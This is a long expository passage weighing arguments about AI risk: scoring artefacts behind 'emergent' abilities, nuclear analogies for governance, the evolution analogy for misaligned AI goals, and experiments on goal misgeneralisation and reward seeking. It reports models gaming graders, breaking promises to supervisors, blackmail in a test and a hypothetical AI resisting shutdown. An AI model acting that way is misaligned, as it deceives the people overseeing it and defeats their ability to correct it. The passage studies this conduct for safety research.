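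In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with the same probability, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only when all ten are right, so the chance of getting credit is that probability to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Average number right out of ten | Exact-match score |
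|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 0.90 |

The model improves smoothly in the middle column and seems to leap in the last one. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how close each answer came to the right one, the jumps disappeared and the improvement was steady. They also found that over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities reported on a large collection of tasks appeared under two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing or close to it. They then produced apparent jumps in image networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule. Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains.

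This is strong evidence against inferring a phase transition from a jump in scores, but weaker evidence that jumps don't matter. A program with one wrong token may not run at all, so its user has good reason to care about an exact match. The same arithmetic applies to the agents of 2026. If a task has 100 steps and every step must succeed, an agent that improves from 98.5 to 99.2 per cent accuracy per step will go from completing about 22 to about 45 per cent of its tasks. OpenAI's figures rose by almost exactly the same factor between March and October, and an underlying change this small could account for it.

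Some abrupt changes still appear when the scoring rule changes. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic found that small language models suddenly become better at using earlier text early in their training, just as they form components that find a previous occurrence of a word and copy what followed it. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some tasks stays at chance until a model's error at predicting text falls below a certain level, and that smoother scoring does not remove the threshold. The same year, Hugo Cui and colleagues studied a simplified model of attention, the mechanism by which language models relate one word to another. They proved that the network switches from relying on the positions of words to relying on their meanings when the amount of training data passes a critical value. This switch is a phase transition in the physicist's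 sense, because it follows from the same mathematics.

A sudden change in a model's performance can also have a gradual cause. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to add numbers that wrap around, as hours do on a clock. It first memorised the training examples, and much later it suddenly began to answer new ones correctly. The researchers examined its weights and found that a method that also worked on new examples had been developing steadily long before the scores improved. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained many copies of the same model from different random starting points. On some tasks, each copy either learned the skill or did not, and the share that learned it rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model of each size could have wrongly concluded that the skill appears suddenly at a critical size.

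None of this is an argument for an intelligence explosion. Thorstad accepts that emergence is real, but thinks it falls far short of showing that a few leaps would produce superintelligence. Water, for example, freezes once at 0 °C, and further cooling doesn't set off a series of ever-larger changes.

### Nuclear history as a model for governing AI

Policy writers who compare AI with nuclear technology mostly draw on the history of weapons, treaties and power stations, and seldom on neutron physics. The political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 such works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025). The works covered the early years of a powerful technology, rivalry between states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

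Many writers discuss an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Critics reply that inspectors can track uranium far more easily than software, that private companies lead AI development, and that governments no longer share the kind of agreement about the danger that they had after Hiroshima. Some writers therefore propose controlling advanced chips the way governments control uranium and plutonium. Chips are physical objects, few companies can make the best ones, and training a leading model takes very large numbers of them.

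The proposal partly meets the causal condition. Controls on uranium and plutonium work because every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, and training a leading model now similarly requires a great many chips. But chips don't emit radiation that a detector could find. People can also copy a model's trained weights and run them on far fewer chips than training required, whereas someone who steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium or plutonium. The analogy therefore supports controls on who trains the largest models more strongly than controls on who uses a model whose weights are already public.

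Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful without being close. It gives analysts a vocabulary for rivalry between states. "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", for example, adapts mutual assured destruction to a world in which each power could sabotage another's attempt to dominate with AI. The comparison also makes bold proposals respectable, because statesmen once took equally bold ones seriously, and it offers past failures as warnings.

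The warnings still have to pass the test for an argument from analogy. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled nuclear materials and all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. According to one study that Hatz reviews, it did so because the plan seemed designed to preserve American dominance, so rivals would also reject an AI agreement that locked in one country's lead. This is a good argument despite the many differences between chips and uranium, because mistrust between governments caused the plan to fail and the same mistrust exists today.

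Nuclear safety rules are harder to apply to AI. Some writers want AI developers to show in advance that certain risks are below a set limit, as nuclear plant operators must. Reactor engineers can calculate *k* and estimate how often a pump will fail. AI developers have no comparable theory of their systems, so a regulator who borrowed the rule would have to rely mostly on evidence from tests.

### Explosions and tipping points in official language

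In November 2026, official statements from China and Britain, whose governments seldom agree, described AI progress in terms of explosions and tipping points. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay in the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned that a tipping point could be near at which AI improves itself without human direction. His statement, which the Prime Minister's Office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand*, called on nations to agree that people must always keep control of AI.

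Psychologists have tested whether images like these change readers' opinions, which is a separate question from whether the images are accurate. A chair that tips past a certain angle falls without a further push. Burnham's tipping point depends on who directs the research, while Good's explosion depends on how much improvement the research yields, and either could happen without the other. AI systems might run all their own research but make smaller improvements each time, or progress might accelerate sharply while people still approved every step. Burnham's case for human control therefore does not depend on an explosion, although faster progress would give people less time to notice and correct a mistake, as Wiener had feared in 1960.

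## Human evolution as evidence about what trained AI systems will want

People would have less to fear from fast progress if trained AI systems reliably wanted what their makers intended. Yudkowsky doubts that they will, and one of his main reasons comes from human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who spread their genes, yet people came to want other things, such as sweet food and sex, and many now use contraception. In this debate, an AI system "wants" something if it steers towards it in a range of circumstances, whether or not it feels anything.

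### What selection favoured

A gene can spread through its carrier's children and through other relatives who carry it. Inclusive genetic fitness counts both routes. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives tends to spread if *rB* > *C*, where *r* measures how closely the helper and the relative are related, *B* is the number of extra offspring the relative has, and *C* is the number of offspring the helper gives up. For full sisters, *r* is 1/2. A woman who gives up one child so that her sister can raise three more satisfies the rule, because 1/2 × 3 > 1.

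Fitness is an individual's expected number of offspring rather than the number it happens to produce, as Symons (1990) notes in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, following the biologist Alan Grafen. If lightning kills one of two identical twins in childhood, the twins still had the same fitness. Only differences in design, such as a keener sense of smell, produce adaptations.

### The argument from ice cream and contraception

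1. Over many generations, natural selection favoured genes whose effects on people led to more copies of those genes.
2. Some of these genes shaped brains that wanted particular things, such as sweet food and sex. In ancestral conditions, getting those things usually helped people to have surviving children.
3. Conditions changed. People now satisfy the same wants with ice cream, artificial sweeteners and sex with contraception, which do little or nothing to spread their genes.
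4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection. Both keep whatever performs well by some measure, and neither has to make that measure a goal of the thing it produces.
5. Trained AI systems will therefore want things that their developers did not intend, and the difference may appear only when the systems gain new abilities or meet new conditions.

Step 4 is the mapping and step 5 is the inference. Some writers claim only that such a mismatch can happen, while others claim that it almost certainly will. Evidence for the first claim may not support the second.

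Yudkowsky set out the human half of the argument in two essays in 2007. In *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, he drew on the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides. Fifty thousand years ago, he wrote, taste buds directed people to sugar and fat, which were scarce. Taste buds haven't changed since, but a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything people could find then. He compared them to a Phillips screwdriver, which doesn't reshape itself when its owner needs to turn a flat-head screw.

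In *Thou Art Godshatter*, he asked why people don't simply care about inclusive genetic fitness. One reason he gave was that no brain contained the concept until very recently. Another was that an animal cannot work out that eating fat in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring. Genes that made fat taste good led animals to eat it without any foresight. When human ancestors became able to make complex plans, they planned how to get more of the rewards they already had. The single criterion of genetic fitness had turned into "a thousand shards of desire". Neither essay is about AI.

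In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues gave the argument a technical vocabulary. They call a training process such as gradient descent the base optimizer, because it searches for weights that score well on a chosen measure, the base objective. The network it finds may itself search for plans that score well by an internal criterion. They call such a network a mesa-optimizer and its criterion the mesa-objective. In their comparison, evolution is the base optimizer and human brains are mesa-optimizers. Plants are not mesa-optimizers, because they only carry out responses that selection has shaped.

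The vocabulary separates two ways training can go wrong. Outer alignment fails when the base objective differs from what the programmers want, which was Wiener's worry about the purpose put into the machine. Inner alignment fails when the mesa-objective differs from the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate inner misalignment with an agent that learns to find the door in a maze. Every door in training is red, so an agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things get the same score. If someone then paints the doors blue and leaves other red objects in the maze, the second agent will skilfully find those objects instead of the doors.

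In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues called the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. They did not expect it to hold up under intense scrutiny and based their case on other arguments.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares relied on the evolution analogy much more heavily in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which includes a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares explained that a small difference between what people pursued and what helped them survive became a large one when technology brought fast food and Oreos. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI systems to fail in a similar way. The book says the preferences of a mature AI will be "practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". It uses evolution to help argue that a mismatch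 is nearly certain, while the 2019 paper had used it to prove that one is possible.

### Three mappings

The answer depends on which part of biology corresponds to the training of an AI system. Writers have proposed at least three mappings.

| | Natural selection as training | Lifetime learning as training | Selective breeding as training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterpart of the weights | The genome | The connections in one person's brain | The genome of a breed |
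| Counterpart of the training score | Gene copies left | Rewards in the brain, such as sweetness and relief from pain | The breeder's judgement of each animal |
| Who or what sets the score | The environment | The genome, which builds the brain's reward system | The breeder |
| Typical failure | People pursue a stand-in for fitness | People learn to like something harmful that feels good | Animals pass the breeder's test in an unwelcome way |
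| What to expect of trained AI | Wants that differ from the training goal and are hard to foresee | Wants that follow the rewards, whether or not the rewards were well chosen | Roughly the chosen traits, with side effects |

The main weakness of the first mapping, the one in the numbered argument, is the genome's small size. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, on the book's website, puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four, so it carries 2 bits, and the genome comes to about 750 megabytes. A brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, far too many for the genes to set one by one. But gradient descent adjusts every weight in a model. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, has 405 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up about 810 gigabytes, more than a thousand times as much as the genome.

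Both sides cite the difference between how natural selection and gradient descent shape behavior, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that natural selection could influence people's motives only coarsely, through genes, so its loose control over them tells us little about a method that sets every weight directly. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the small genome is one reason people are as kind as they are. Our ancestors did better if others thought they were good friends, and the simplest way for a handful of genes to achieve this was to make people who really were friendly. Gradient descent, they argue, has room to store enormous numbers of friendly-looking patterns of conversation without producing any friendly motive.

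These positions are compatible. Direct training may give developers closer control over what a system does in training while leaving more possible reasons for why it does it. But Yudkowsky and Soares also concede on their website that gradient descent would probably not produce human motives even in a copy of the ancestral environment. AI training therefore lacks the particular causes that gave people a sweet tooth or a sense of loyalty. The first mapping then supports only the general point that a score does not determine the motives of whatever achieves it.

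The second mapping compares evolution to the choices AI developers make before training, and gradient descent to learning within one person's lifetime. A forum post called *natural selection vs gradient descent* observes that selection acted on the brain's architecture, its initial state and its rules for learning. AI developers choose the equivalents of these before training begins. Barnett and colleagues prefer this comparison because learning, like gradient descent, acts directly on the connections that produce behaviour. They give an example in which you do get what you train for: a child who grows up where everyone regards lending at interest as immoral will very probably come to agree.

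On this mapping, a taste for ice cream is an ordinary success of training, because the brain rewards sugar and a child who eats ice cream learns to like it. Yudkowsky's own 2007 account had the same two levels, with genes building the rewards and the animal learning how to get them. The mapping still gives some cause for concern, since pupils who get marks for right answers sometimes learn to cheat. People are also born with hunger, fear and an interest in other people, while a language model's training starts from random weights.

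The third mapping compares AI training to selective breeding, in which a person chooses which animals reproduce. *The Standard Analogy*, an online dialogue between an optimist named Simplicia and a pessimist named Doomimir, discusses breeding at length. Simplicia cites loyal dogs and meaty livestock as successes. Doomimir replies with two failures. When experimenters selected for small insect populations, they got insects that ate one another's larvae. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in a shared coop, they got bullies whose neighbours laid fewer.

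In the 1990s the geneticist William Muir bred hens by selecting whole cages for their total egg output instead of picking the best individual layers. Within a few generations, yearly deaths in the cages fell from 68 per cent to about 9 per cent, and egg production more than doubled. Selecting the best individual layers had predictably led to bullying, and selecting by cage removed it. This supports Simplicia's view that the results of selection mainly surprise people who haven't thought about what they are selecting for.

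Selective breeding matches AI training better than natural selection does in one important respect, because developers, like breeders, look at the results and change the criterion. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that careful breeding for friendliness would plausibly keep working far beyond present human abilities. Breeding is therefore an equally good source for the analogy that gives a much more hopeful answer, so the answer to the fourth of the five questions counts against the claim that unintended wants are nearly certain. But an AI system, unlike a dog, might understand the test well enough to pass it on purpose, so breeding is weakest as evidence about the most capable systems.

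### Is fitness a goal at all?

Some critics reject the first step of the argument, that natural selection aimed at fitness, because fitness only measures how strongly selection favours a trait. If a breeder lets only pale moths mate, genes for paleness will have high fitness, but it would be odd to say that the breeder is selecting for fitness rather than paleness. In nature, the favoured trait also changes. Dark peppered moths spread in English cities when soot blackened the trees, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Developers usually keep the goal of training much steadier.

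The same point applies to reward in AI training. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each step replaces the weights *w* with *w* + η*R*∇ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave its answer, *R* is the reward for that answer and η is a constant that scales the step. Doubling *R* doubles the length of the step. The reward determines how much training raises the probability of an answer, but nothing in the formula adds a description of the reward to the weights.

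The critics add that people mostly still want what selection favoured in their ancestors, including sex, children, status and the safety of their families. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide, and foragers tended to have fewer children than farmers. On this view, human motives have carried over well to modern life, and the example of human evolution should make people more hopeful about AI.

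Defenders of the analogy can accept nearly all of this. They need only say that certain wants spread because of an effect they had, whether or not anyone calls that effect a goal, and that people kept the wants when the effect disappeared. They also point out that old wants can produce new behaviour. People have always hated disease, but they have been able to wipe out smallpox only in the last few centuries. An AI system that kept the same wants while gaining new abilities could surprise its developers just as much.

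The objection does show that people's indifference to counting their genes isn't evidence of failure, since selection never required them to care. The evidence is in step 3, in the cases where a want no longer has the effect it once had.

### Fresh training or an old product?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, a reply to a related argument about sudden jumps in ability, objects that evolution has a stage with no counterpart in AI training. Animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the balance of inherited traits passes to the next generation. Each modern person's brain has therefore learned from the beginning in modern conditions, with ice cream available, rather than learning in ancestral conditions and then being moved to a city.

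The argument from human evolution is supposed to be a warning about a system that trains in one setting and then works in another. A new model trained in a setting that rewarded ice cream would be a different case, and nobody would be surprised when it sought it out.

Pope is right about the brain's learned connections but wrong about its rewards. The sense of taste that makes sugar pleasant evolved under old conditions and now operates under new ones. Its nearest counterpart in AI is the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A company may design a grader while its models are weak and keep using it once they are strong enough to find bad answers that score well. On this reading, the ice cream example is a warning about leaving graders unchanged as models improve, which is more specific than the original argument and easier to act on.

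### Have humans failed by evolution's measure?

Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that humans are one of evolution's great successes when measured by copies of their genes. The human population has grown from a few million before farming to more than 8 billion now. What people wanted evidently led them to spread their genes very well, even as they gained the powers that were supposed to break the connection between their wants and genetic success.

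Defenders of the analogy reply that very few men donate to sperm banks, even though a man who cared about spreading his genes could father dozens or even hundreds of children that way with little effort. Birth rates have also fallen below the replacement level of about 2.1 children per woman in more than half the world's countries.

Cannell's population figure shows what people's wants have led to so far, while the sperm-bank example shows what people do when an easy way to spread their genes conflicts with, or is irrelevant to, what they want. A developer would need both kinds of information about an AI system. Good results over many years would be reassuring, but they would not show what the system would do if an easier way to satisfy its wants appeared.

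### What the argument would rule out

Barnett and colleagues complain that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory cannot be tested. Millions of people use AI systems every day in situations that training never covered, and rarely catch them plotting. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that training selects for friendly behaviour, so friendly behaviour reveals little about what produces it. Barnett and colleagues compare this with suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade biscuits of being a poisoner. A poisoner might also bring in biscuits, but nobody should believe the coworker is one without specific evidence.

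The book's online material does offer evidence, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and a chatbot that praised Hitler. Barnett and colleagues reply that all these behaviours are recognisably human, so they fit a theory of human drives better than one of alien drives. They also note that these behaviours are rare.

Their complaint is fair as far as it concerns superintelligent systems, because a theory that predicts good behaviour now and catastrophe later gains no support from good behaviour now. The comparison with the colleague is less convincing, because people know much more about why other people bring in biscuits than about why a trained network gives a friendly answer. The weaker claim, that a system can learn a stand-in for the training goal and follow the stand-in when the two conflict, does make definite predictions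 about present systems.

The forum post *Does evolution ~= AI have predictive power apart from doom?* lists some further, tentative parallels. For example, researchers can often add the weight changes from training on two different tasks and get a model that can do both. Similarly, an organism that inherits the genes for two unrelated disorders often has both. These parallels have no obvious connection with what a system wants, so they fail Hesse's causal condition as support for step 5.

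Robin Hanson thinks the argument proves too much. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, written the day the book came out, he points out that selection and culture will also change our own descendants, so if nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, we should expect those descendants to be joyless and to kill anyone weaker. A commenter replied that people who love fun can deliberately pass that love on, just as an engineer can safely alter an engine that random changes would ruin. This reply assumes that deliberate choices can shape what a later mind values, and critics of the book say that this is also true of training.

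### Does the human case add any evidence?

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has asked whether human evolution adds anything to what people could already work out by thinking about training in general. The general argument is that many different networks can achieve the same low error on the training examples but may behave differently elsewhere, so developers can't tell from the low error alone which network they have. Somebody who accepts this argument doesn't need evolutionary examples, such as the human taste for ice cream, to support it.

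Human evolution shows that selection can produce minds whose goals differ from what they were selected for, as Hubinger and colleagues claimed. It is very poor evidence of how often this happens, because it is a single case and the people who cite it chose it knowing how it turned out. Other species add little. They have not developed contraception or ice cream. Keynes also argued that further cases strengthen a generalization only if they differ from the earlier ones, but all these species, like humans, have a small genome and evolved with no one inspecting the results.

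In Bartha's terms, the analogy with human evolution was a good reason to investigate whether training can produce unintended aims when there were few capable AI systems to examine. Researchers can now train a model, change its circumstances and see what it pursues. Their results have largely replaced the human case as evidence that it can.

### Agents that ran past the coin

Lauro Langosco and colleagues produced the best-known early examples in 2022. They trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game where the player jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully. They also trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and it kept going to that corner after they moved the cheese.

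Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the skill carries over to new conditions but the intended goal does not. It is the red-door example in a real system, and it confirms the weaker version of step 5 without evidence from biology. The agents' mistake was predictable, since nothing in the training levels distinguished reaching the coin from reaching the end. It became much less common when the researchers placed the coin at random in a few per cent of the levels. The result favours none of the three mappings, since all of them allow for such stand-in goals. But the ease of the fix counts against the view that nobody can foresee or influence what an agent learns to pursue.

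### Traits that spread without a reward

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, November 2026) applies the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe selection in biology, to AI training. It treats a model's possible answers as a population in which a training step makes some answers more likely and others less likely. If ω is an answer's new probability divided by its old one, and *s* is how strongly the answer shows some trait, then the average level of the trait changes by the covariance of ω and *s*. A second term covers cases in which the answers stay the same but their traits change, and it is zero for any trait that an observer can read from the answer itself.

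Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers agree with a hint from the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of these answers by 1.2 on average, so they now make up 48 per cent. The covariance between agreeing with the hint and the multiplier is 0.4 × 1.2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.08, which equals the change. The trait spreads if it tends to occur in answers that become more likely, even if the reward is not defined in terms of it.

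Soubki and colleagues tested this with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They gave it multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer, and rewarded only correct answers. The suggestion was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the run. Each run had 100 training steps, and in each step the model answered 16 new questions eight times each. They then measured whether changing a wrong suggestion changed the model's answer.

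Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong one. The effect stayed close to zero when the suggestions were right 10 or 25 per cent of the time, and in a run with no suggestions. The questions had four options, so a suggestion that is right 25 per cent of the time is no better than a guess, but one that is right half the time is worth following if the model cannot do the sum.

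This closely resembles the human sweet tooth. Following the suggestion helped in training, as eating sweet food helped our ancestors, and the habit persisted when it stopped helping. The result is also evidence against the hope that direct control over the weights is enough to prevent a model from learning stand-ins for the intended goal, since gradient descent adjusted this model's weights directly and still taught it to follow suggestions.

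The study itself draws a comparison with breeding. Starting in 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred silver foxes for tameness alone, and within a few generations some had floppy ears, curled tails and spotted coats. The foxes are a weaker parallel than the sweet tooth because floppy ears did nothing to make a fox tame, whereas following the suggestion did earn the model reward. Kathryn Lord and colleagues also pointed out in 2019 that Belyaev's foxes came from fur-farm stock in which some of the traits had already appeared.

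The Price equation follows from the definition of an average, so it holds for any population whose proportions change, including moths, answers and the customers of a shop. Its close fit to the measurements, within 0.033 at the end of training, therefore does not show that training is like evolution in any further way. The equation does clear up one confusion in the debate, because it shows that the exact counterpart of fitness is ω, the growth in an answer's probability. The reward is only one cause of ω, just as the breeder's preference for pale moths is only one cause of a moth's fitness.

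### Models that learn about their grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was doing what its developers wanted or what it believed the grader would reward. The two usually coincide, so the researchers separated them. They examined versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training.

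1. They used a language model to write thousands of documents, such as news articles and memos, that described an imaginary world. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.
2. They trained one copy of o3 on each set, so that each copy acquired a different belief about the grader. The documents did not describe how AI models behave, which left the copies nothing to imitate.
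3. They gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish the task.
4. They compared how often each copy broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
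|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern, as did tests of harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. The versions differed much less when the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing documents. The increase in siding with the grader was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

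Højmark and colleagues also tested models that others had trained to cheat for reward. In one such version of the open model gpt-oss-120b, changing the model's belief about the grader shifted one coding habit by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 in the original. In a version of Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points, up from 2 in the original.

These results support the warning from evolution only superficially. The late version of o3 did things its developers did not want, but its failure was nearly the reverse of the human one. People don't care how many copies of their genes they leave, even after they learn about natural selection. The late version of o3 paid close attention to what it believed the score depended on, and changed its behaviour when that belief changed.

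Yudkowsky's 2007 essay suggests a reason for the difference. Our ancestors could not pursue inclusive genetic fitness because they had no concept of it. A language model has read a great deal about how companies train AI systems, so it can represent the grader and aim directly at satisfying it. Our ancestors' lack of such a concept helped produce the human outcome, and the model does have one, so the result counts against the first mapping as a guide to capable models. It fits the second better, because people do learn what pleases whoever rewards them. It fits breeding only if the animal has worked out what the breeder is looking for.

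This makes the problem harder to repair than the one in CoinRun. There, more varied training levels taught agents that running right was not enough. A model that aims at the grader's approval will do well on every kind of task, as long as it can guess what the grader wants. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by van der Weij and colleagues in December 2026, gives a mathematical framework for such effects. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, will favour strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If that is right, variety removes narrow stand-ins for the intended goal, such as "go right", but encourages reward seeking, which is a very general one.

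### Teaching reasons

Developers can also train on the behaviour they want and check whether it carries over. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic compared several ways of doing this on older versions of Claude. When they trained a model directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas, its score on that test improved but its results in separate audits did not. When they trained a model to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas, its misbehaviour on the test fell to about zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. It also helped to train on documents that explain how Claude should act and why, and on stories about AI systems that behave well.

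The first of these results resembles breeding for a show, where the animals improve by the judges' standard but perhaps not by any other. The others have no counterpart in breeding or natural selection, because nobody can explain to a dog why it should be gentle. Children do learn partly from reasons, advice and stories, so these results favour the lifetime-learning mapping, though not strongly. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

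## Human evolution as evidence for a sudden jump in AI capability

Human brains are much the same as they were 100,000 years ago, when people made stone tools, yet people have since built aircraft and nuclear weapons. Soares (2022), in *A central AI alignment problem*, used this history to predict a "sharp left turn" in AI. He expects that some AI system will begin to work well in fields far outside its training, but that its good behaviour will not carry over to them. The warning about behaviour repeats the argument from contraception and ice cream, but Soares also makes a separate claim that AI abilities may grow suddenly because human abilities did.

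### General intelligence as the cause

Natural selection never favoured good rocket engineers over bad ones, but human brains, which evolved under other pressures, could plan a Moon landing. Soares adds that on simple measures such as airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity, the performance of life on Earth rose sharply once humans arrived. He expects an AI system to master physics, bioengineering and psychology in a similar way, without specific training for its most skilled feats.

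Soares compares good reasoning to an "attractor well", like a bowl in which a marble rolls to the bottom from any starting point. Training on many different tasks rewards the same habits of accurate and useful thinking, so different systems should end up with them. He argues that nothing comparable pulls a system's aims towards what its developers want. In his example, a company trains an AI system to let certain characters remove it from video games, finds that the training works, and concludes that alignment is easy. After a sudden jump in capability, the system still reasons well but starts trying to avoid shutdown.

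This prediction differs from Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines. People overtook every other animal without being able to redesign their own brains, and Soares thinks an AI system could do something similar. He attributes the human jump to a kind of general intelligence that chimpanzees lack. But he identifies this intelligence mainly by what it achieved, which makes it hard to check whether an AI system has it. He knew that some people credited the jump to culture instead, and chose not to argue the point in that essay.

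### Culture as the cause

Pope argued in 2023 that culture explains the whole jump in human capability, and that a similar jump can't happen in AI development.

1. Nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, so a species changes mainly through the slow selection of genes.
2. Humans found a way to pass on part of what they learn, through speech, teaching and eventually writing.
3. Learning is far faster than natural selection. Once knowledge could build up from one generation to the next, human abilities grew much faster than before.
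4. AI training already keeps what it learns, because each step of gradient descent starts from the weights that the earlier steps produced.
5. AI developers therefore cannot get a human-sized jump by ending this loss, because they never suffered it.

Pope supports the third step with a rough calculation. If a brain changes twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation. If one ten-thousandth of this learning reaches the next generation, culture passes on about 120,000 updates in the time natural selection completes one round. He concludes that culture advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genes. The estimate depends on one update in a brain being worth at least as much as one round of selection, and nobody knows whether it is. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, culture would still advance about a thousand times faster.

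Developers usually start each new model from random weights, which discards the computation that went into the last one. The fourth step seems to overlook this. Pope replies that each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on, or about 11 per cent as much as the newest one. Even perfect reuse would therefore save little, whereas our ancestors had been losing almost everything each generation learned.

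### What happened to our ancestors?

Research on cultural evolution partly supports Pope. *Light Will be Thrown* (2016), a review of the field, reports that several animal species have traditions but that humans are probably the only species whose culture accumulates. It cites the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares faithful transmission to a ratchet that keeps new knowledge from being lost. On this view, clever birds and primates can invent things but lack a good way to pass them on.

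Other animals avoid some of this loss, though, because the young imitate their parents and beavers inherit dams. If passing on more knowledge is so useful and evolution has found several ways to do it, Pope needs to explain why only humans made such a jump in capability. Perhaps these methods pass on too little. A young beaver that inherits a dam gets no explanation of how to improve it. Or perhaps our ancestors could already pass on a lot of knowledge and lacked something else, such as fire, symbols or trade between specialists.

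*Two Cognitive Transitions Underlying the Capacity for Cultural Evolution* (2018) proposes that two shifts in how our ancestors thought, spread over more than two million years, made open-ended culture possible. The paper calls this explanation speculative. If the explanation is right, the ability to accumulate knowledge came partly from better thinking, which is closer to Soares's view.

The comparison with human evolution also leaves unclear what a "sudden" jump would mean for AI. A hundred thousand years is about 5,000 human generations, which is short for natural selection but long enough for an enormous amount of learning. In AI, 5,000 generations might take only days if each corresponds to a training step, but more than 800 years if each corresponds to a new model and a company releases one every two months. The comparison does not establish which correspondence is right, so it cannot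 be used to predict when a jump would happen or how fast it would be.

### Pope's conditions for a repeat

Pope lists what a developer would have to do to reproduce the human jump for the same reasons.

1. Deliberately create an inner learner, as evolution created the brain, with a training goal that makes no mention of human values.
2. Give this inner learner billions of times more power to improve itself than the outer process has.
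3. Let it run without supervision or limits from the outer process.

He compares this to a car maker that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars would explode, but other car makers would learn nothing from them about their own designs. He also notes that one well-known method with an inner and an outer learning process used only 10 to 40 times more computation in the inner process than in the outer one. Other researchers later got about the same performance with almost no inner computation.

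Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to each condition. He argues that an inner learner would have the same effects whether or not anyone intended to create it. It would only need to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks, and the figure of billions is arbitrary. He accepts that natural selection supervises human culture to some extent, since communities of celibate monks cannot grow by having children, but says this has not made people care about spreading their genes.

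These are fair objections to the list as a set of requirements. Only the second condition concerns how fast abilities grow. The first and third mostly concern whether the learner's aims are good and whether anyone can correct them, and a supervised learner with excellent aims could still improve suddenly. But Mowshowitz's objection to the figure of billions works better against a claim that AI is safe than against Pope's claim about the size of the jump, because a learner only twice as fast as the process that built it would not produce a jump like the one humans made.

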